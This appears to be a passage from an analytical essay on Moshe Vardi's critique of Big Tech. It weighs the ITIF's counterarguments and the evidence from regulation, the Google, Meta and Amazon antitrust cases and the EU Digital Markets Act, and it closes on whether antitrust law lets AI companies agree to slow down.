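Voters are already making part of society's choice, although Vardi did not say which institution should make it. He described residents across the political spectrum resisting data centres near their homes. A month later, Americans voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan. At least on this issue, corporate power has not prevented the public from deciding, although a vote on where to build a data centre does not determine what its computers will do.

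Vardi admits in that interview that he is no business expert, but this does not weaken his point, because he doesn't need that expertise to argue that society should choose its own goals. That argument alone does not show that the size of particular companies prevents society from doing so.

### If they are so powerful, why do governments keep suing them?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose donors have included Google and Microsoft, argues that critics exaggerate Big Tech's power. *The Tech Oligarchy That Isn't* (2025) points out that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration brought major cases against these companies, and that the second Trump administration promised to continue. ITIF argues that the government would not keep targeting the companies if they had captured it. It describes the technology executives at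 Trump's 2025 inauguration as supplicants.

ITIF adds that Big Tech makes up just over 3% of the US economy, while John D. Rockefeller's fortune alone equalled 1.5% of GDP in 1937. ITIF is comparing economic activity with wealth. The five companies' market value was already nearly a fifth of US GDP when Vardi wrote about them in 2019.

The point about lawsuits is stronger, and it refutes the view that the companies control the government. But Vardi's claim is more modest, and a company that can't stop a lawsuit may still be able to help stop a bill. Prosecutors can sue under antitrust laws that are over a century old, while a new law on privacy or AI has to get through Congress.

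Recent policy on AI fits both views. The White House has relied on voluntary self-policing by the leading AI developers, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Yet in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents. If executives really are supplicants, that is little comfort to Vardi, because a president who can threaten companies can also excuse them in return for loyalty.

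### Would smaller companies behave better?

Size may not be the cause of the harm, since a small firm can also profit from building profiles of its users. ITIF lists TikTok, X, Reddit and YouTube among Meta's rivals for people's attention, and most of these services also make money from targeted advertising. Competition might even make the harm worse, since a company that stopped trying to hold people's attention would lose advertising to rivals that kept trying.

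Vardi's column does not answer this question, because he criticised the companies' business model and their power together. But size could affect accountability even if it does not cause the harm. Suppose a privacy law would cost an industry $100 million a year. A company that held the whole market would gain from spending up to that amount each year to stop the law. If 100 equal companies shared the market, each would lose $1 million a year and would hope the others paid for the lobbying.

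Trade associations partly overcome this problem. American car dealers are mostly local businesses, yet together they have persuaded many states to restrict direct sales by carmakers to customers. Breaking up Meta might therefore weaken the industry's lobbying, but probably not by much.

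## Which remedies has Vardi endorsed, and what happened where they were tried?

### Cars, laws and innovation

Vardi's first remedy, regulation, would change what the law allows technology companies to do but leave them at their present size. In January 2019 he used car safety as his model. Crashes kill more than a million people a year, but he pointed out that the fatality rate had been falling for over a century. He credited safer cars, safer roads, driving licences and laws against drunk driving.

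American figures mostly support him. US road deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million miles driven in 1921 to about 1.3 in 2023. Roughly four-fifths of that fall came before Congress introduced national vehicle safety standards in 1966. By then states had long been licensing drivers and building better roads, so much of the early progress still came from public policy, though carmakers had also improved brakes and tyres to win customers.

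The comparison with car safety is also weaker because carmakers don't profit from crashes, while advertising companies build profiles of people's browsing on purpose. A law against profiling would take away those companies' main source of income, which seat-belt laws didn't do to Ford. The harm from profiling is harder to measure as well, because people disagree about how much it hurts them, whereas crash deaths can be counted.

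Such a law would also discourage investment in tracking software. Vardi answered the slogan "regulation stifles innovation" by saying that chilling some innovation is "the whole point". He added that regulation can encourage innovation too, as it did when rules made cars safer and more fuel-efficient. A ban on advertising based on personal data might similarly push companies to get better at matching advertisements to the page, for example by advertising running shoes beside a report on a marathon.

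This answers the slogan but leaves out the cost of complying with a new law. A company with a billion users can easily afford the lawyers it needs, but a small rival may not be able to. After the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites at first used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and that concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%. A law aimed at surveillance capitalism can therefore make the problem of size worse.

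### What Vardi has signed about monopolies

Vardi's most direct endorsement of action against monopolies is in the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019), which lists him as a co-author. The manifesto is the founding text of a movement that wants human values to shape technology. One of its 11 principles is that regulators "need to intervene with tech monopolies", because these concentrate market power and stifle innovation. The manifesto does not specify the intervention, which could be anything from a fine to a forced sale.

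A later plain-language version of the *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* has a much stronger heading, "Break up unhealthy tech monopolies". An EU project called EUDHIT wrote this version, so the heading is not evidence of Vardi's view. Even under that heading, the version calls only for regulators to be ready to act.

The movement also published an open letter urging the EU to fully enforce its digital laws, and Digital Humanism (2025) presented the letter to a committee of the European Parliament. The published list of supporters includes several of Vardi's co-authors on the manifesto, such as Hannes Werthner and Edward Lee, but not Vardi. His absence is weak evidence of his opinion, since the letter concerns European law and he works in Texas.

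In his own columns, Vardi supports laws against harmful business practices and wants technology corporations to have less power. He has cited Tim Wu on antitrust, apparently with approval, and suggested a constitutional amendment on corporate rights. In these texts, he does not call for breaking up any particular company or choose between breaking companies up and regulating their conduct. Because he has no detailed plan to test, the court cases below are a test of antitrust in general.

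His two remedies also conflict on innovation. In the manifesto, he and his co-authors complain that monopolies stifle innovation, but in his column he wants the law to stifle some of it. These positions are compatible if society first decides which innovations it wants, but antitrust courts do not make that decision. A judge who opens the advertising market to more rivals will probably increase innovation in advertising, including better ways of tracking people.

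### Should a court split a company or regulate it?

The main argument for a structural remedy is that it changes a company's incentives. An auction house that owns one of the bidders has a reason to favour that bidder. Selling the bidder removes that reason, so nobody has to watch for cheating. In a court brief against Google, the Department of Justice (2025) argued that only structural relief would keep the judge from becoming "a Central Planner of the Ad Tech Industry".

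A conduct remedy can start sooner than a breakup and leaves a working product intact, and a judge can adjust it if it fails. But the company still has a motive to restrict competition, so supervisors must recognise each new way it tries to get around the remedy.

Interoperability is usually a conduct remedy, and it weakens the network effect directly. But companies must agree on technical standards and may have to pass personal data to more firms.

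Hovenkamp prefers interoperability to break-ups. He argues that if a platform's low costs or usefulness come from its size, the separated pieces will be worse businesses and will merge again, collude or drive one another out. He also suggests changing who makes a platform's decisions while keeping its assets together. If Amazon's independent sellers voted on how the site ranks products, for example, their decision would be an agreement between competitors, which antitrust law treats more strictly than one firm's choices. However, established sellers might vote to keep newcomers out.

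The economists Robert Crandall and Thomas Hazlett doubt that more antitrust enforcement would help. In *Antitrust Reform in the Digital Era* (2023), they argue that the best-known monopoly cases did less for consumers than reformers believe. The hardest case for sceptics is AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, because competition in long-distance calls grew after it gave up its local telephone companies in 1984. Crandall has argued that a rule giving rival long-distance companies equal access to local lines could have achieved this without a break-up. AT&T's settlement included both the rule and the break-up, so nobody can say for certain which of them increased competition.

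### Google Search

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google on October 20, 2020, according to the case's *Final Judgment*. They alleged that Google had protected its monopoly in search by paying to be the exclusive default on phones and browsers. The payments totaled tens of billions of dollars a year, according to the department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken the law.

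The government then asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals and supply them with search results and advertisements. The order also covers some AI products, which makes it harder for Google to repeat the strategy with chatbots.

Mehta still allowed Google to pay for default placement, partly because he feared that a ban would hurt companies that depend on the money, such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. This may be the biggest gap in the remedy. If Google earns 10 cents from a search and a smaller rival earns 4, Google can outbid the rival to be the default, even without an exclusive contract.

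Both sides have appealed. Bloomberg's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported in February that the government would appeal, and in its October brief the government challenges Mehta's refusal to ban the payments. Google contests both the finding that it broke the law and the order to share data. Six years after the lawsuit began, the appeals court had not scheduled oral argument. The delay supports Baer and Wheeler's argument in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets.

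It is too early to know whether the order has helped Google's rivals. Investors do not seem worried. Alphabet's share price rose 45% in the year after Mehta's decision, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026), although enthusiasm for AI explains part of the rise.

### Google's advertising technology

When someone opens a news website, software auctions the advertising space on the page in a fraction of a second. Google owns a leading tool at every stage. Advertisers bid through AdWords, the AdX exchange runs the auction, and the publisher manages its space with an ad server called DFP.

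The Justice Department and several states sued Google over this business in 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for publisher ad servers, where its share was 91%. She rejected a third claim, about networks for advertisers, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026).

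One Google practice, "last look", let AdX see the best rival bid before making its own. Suppose a rival exchange bids $2.00 for a space that an AdX advertiser values at $3.00. Without last look, the advertiser has to guess and might bid $2.60. With it, AdX can win at $2.01, and the publisher gets 59 cents less.

The government wanted Google to sell AdX, and to sell the rest of DFP if competition had not recovered after three years. On September 2, 2026, Brinkema refused, calling divestiture "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. She saw no obvious buyer, expected appeals to delay a sale for years, and worried about small publishers that use DFP for free. She also thought AI might disrupt web advertising anyway, according to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026).

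Instead, Brinkema ordered a form of interoperability. According to the Department of Justice (2026), AdX must send real-time bids to competing ad servers, and both AdX and DFP must work with Prebid, an open-source bidding system. A publisher should then be able to leave DFP without losing revenue from Google's advertisers. The rules last six years, the period Google had proposed.

This is close to what Hovenkamp recommends, but it will work only if the supervisors are good. Montoya cites trial evidence that whenever Google dropped a practice its customers thought unfair, it introduced another to favour itself. The order also leaves out DV360, the tool that big advertisers use.

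In *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed two critics who disagree about why Google escaped a break-up. Barry Lynn, who runs the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, accused both judges of cowardice. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton put more of the blame on the government for not finding engineers to rebut Google's claim that its systems were almost impossible to separate. He pointed out that Google itself advertises how well its AI rewrites code. If he is right, a better-prepared government could win a break-up under existing law.

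Lynn also believes the lawsuits kept Google from making other disruptive acquisitions. That is plausible but hard to check, and Google still agreed in 2025 to buy the security company Wiz for $32 billion.

The ruling is too recent to have had a measurable effect. Rijo (2026) reported in *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes* that the two sides had 30 days to draft a joint judgment. Private lawsuits may cost Google more. Teads, an advertising company, alleges that rival exchanges would have won 6.88 trillion more advertising slots between 2017 and 2023 if Google had bid through them as well as through its own exchange.

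A forced sale also remains possible in Europe. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for much the same conduct. The Commission holds that only a sale of part of the business would solve the problem, according to Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*.

Neither American remedy does much about surveillance capitalism. Mehta's order gives rivals some of the data Google has collected from its users, and Brinkema's should let more companies compete to show each reader an advertisement. Both may make these markets fairer for businesses while companies continue to profile users.

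### Meta and Amazon

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta in December 2020. It alleged that the company had kept a monopoly in social networking by buying two potential rivals, Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC wanted Meta to sell both. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, so he ordered no remedy. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

The case depended on which services compete with Meta's. The FTC counted only those for keeping up with friends and family, which excluded TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg found that friends' posts now account for only 17% of the time people spend on Facebook and 7% of the time they spend on Instagram. Much of the rest goes to videos like those on TikTok, and he did not think Meta had a monopoly in the larger market that includes such videos.

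Boasberg's finding weakens Vardi's use of Metcalfe's Law, because the number of friends on a service matters less to someone watching strangers' videos. But it does not show that the acquisitions were harmless, because he had to decide whether Meta was a monopolist in 2025, long after Instagram and WhatsApp could have grown into independent competitors.

According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, this defeat and the two Google remedies mean that American agencies have failed in all three attempts to break up a large technology company. Amazon and Apple have yet to go to trial, so there are no remedies to assess in those cases. In the Amazon case, which began in September 2023, the FTC and a group of states allege that the company pressures sellers to use its delivery service and punishes those who offer lower prices elsewhere.

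### The Digital Markets Act

The EU has tried to avoid such long trials. Its Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, to follow a list of rules since March 2024. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide sales for breaking a rule, without having to prove that the breach harmed competition. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

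It also fined Meta €200 million that month, in a case much closer to Vardi's concerns. Meta had told Europeans to pay for Facebook and Instagram or let it combine their personal data for advertising. It later agreed to offer a free version that uses less personal data. This is a rare case of competition law limiting surveillance capitalism, though the fine was tiny for a company Meta's size.

The effects on competition look modest so far. Small browser makers such as Mozilla and Brave reported more new users after phones began asking Europeans to choose a browser, but they had few users to start with. The act also requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with rivals that ask. The first two to connect, in November 2025, were the little-known BirdyChat and Haiket. Signal, a better-known rival, had said it would not join because of its privacy standards.

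The act also has drawbacks. Apple delayed some new features in Europe and blamed the law. Critics see the delay as proof that regulation stifles innovation, while supporters see it as a pressure tactic.

### Can AI companies lawfully agree to slow down?

Antitrust law also forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, which could conflict with AI safety. If several AI companies believed their next models were dangerous, each might want to wait but fear the others would not. An agreement to wait together would solve that problem, but it might be illegal.

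In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The plaintiffs face a difficulty because rivals can each say they favour a slowdown without having agreed on one.

If there were an agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 an association of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could argue that a shared safety standard is different from a ban on price competition, but few would want to be the first to test that argument in court.

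Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Companies could use these talks to protect their profits or keep out newcomers. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, already regards AI executives' warnings about their own technology as misdirection. A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid the problem, because companies that obeyed it wouldn't need to make a deal with one another.

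Vardi does not raise this conflict in the columns discussed here, but it complicates the manifesto's call for more competition. Three leading AI companies could plausibly agree to wait and could check on each other's compliance, but both would be much harder with thirty.
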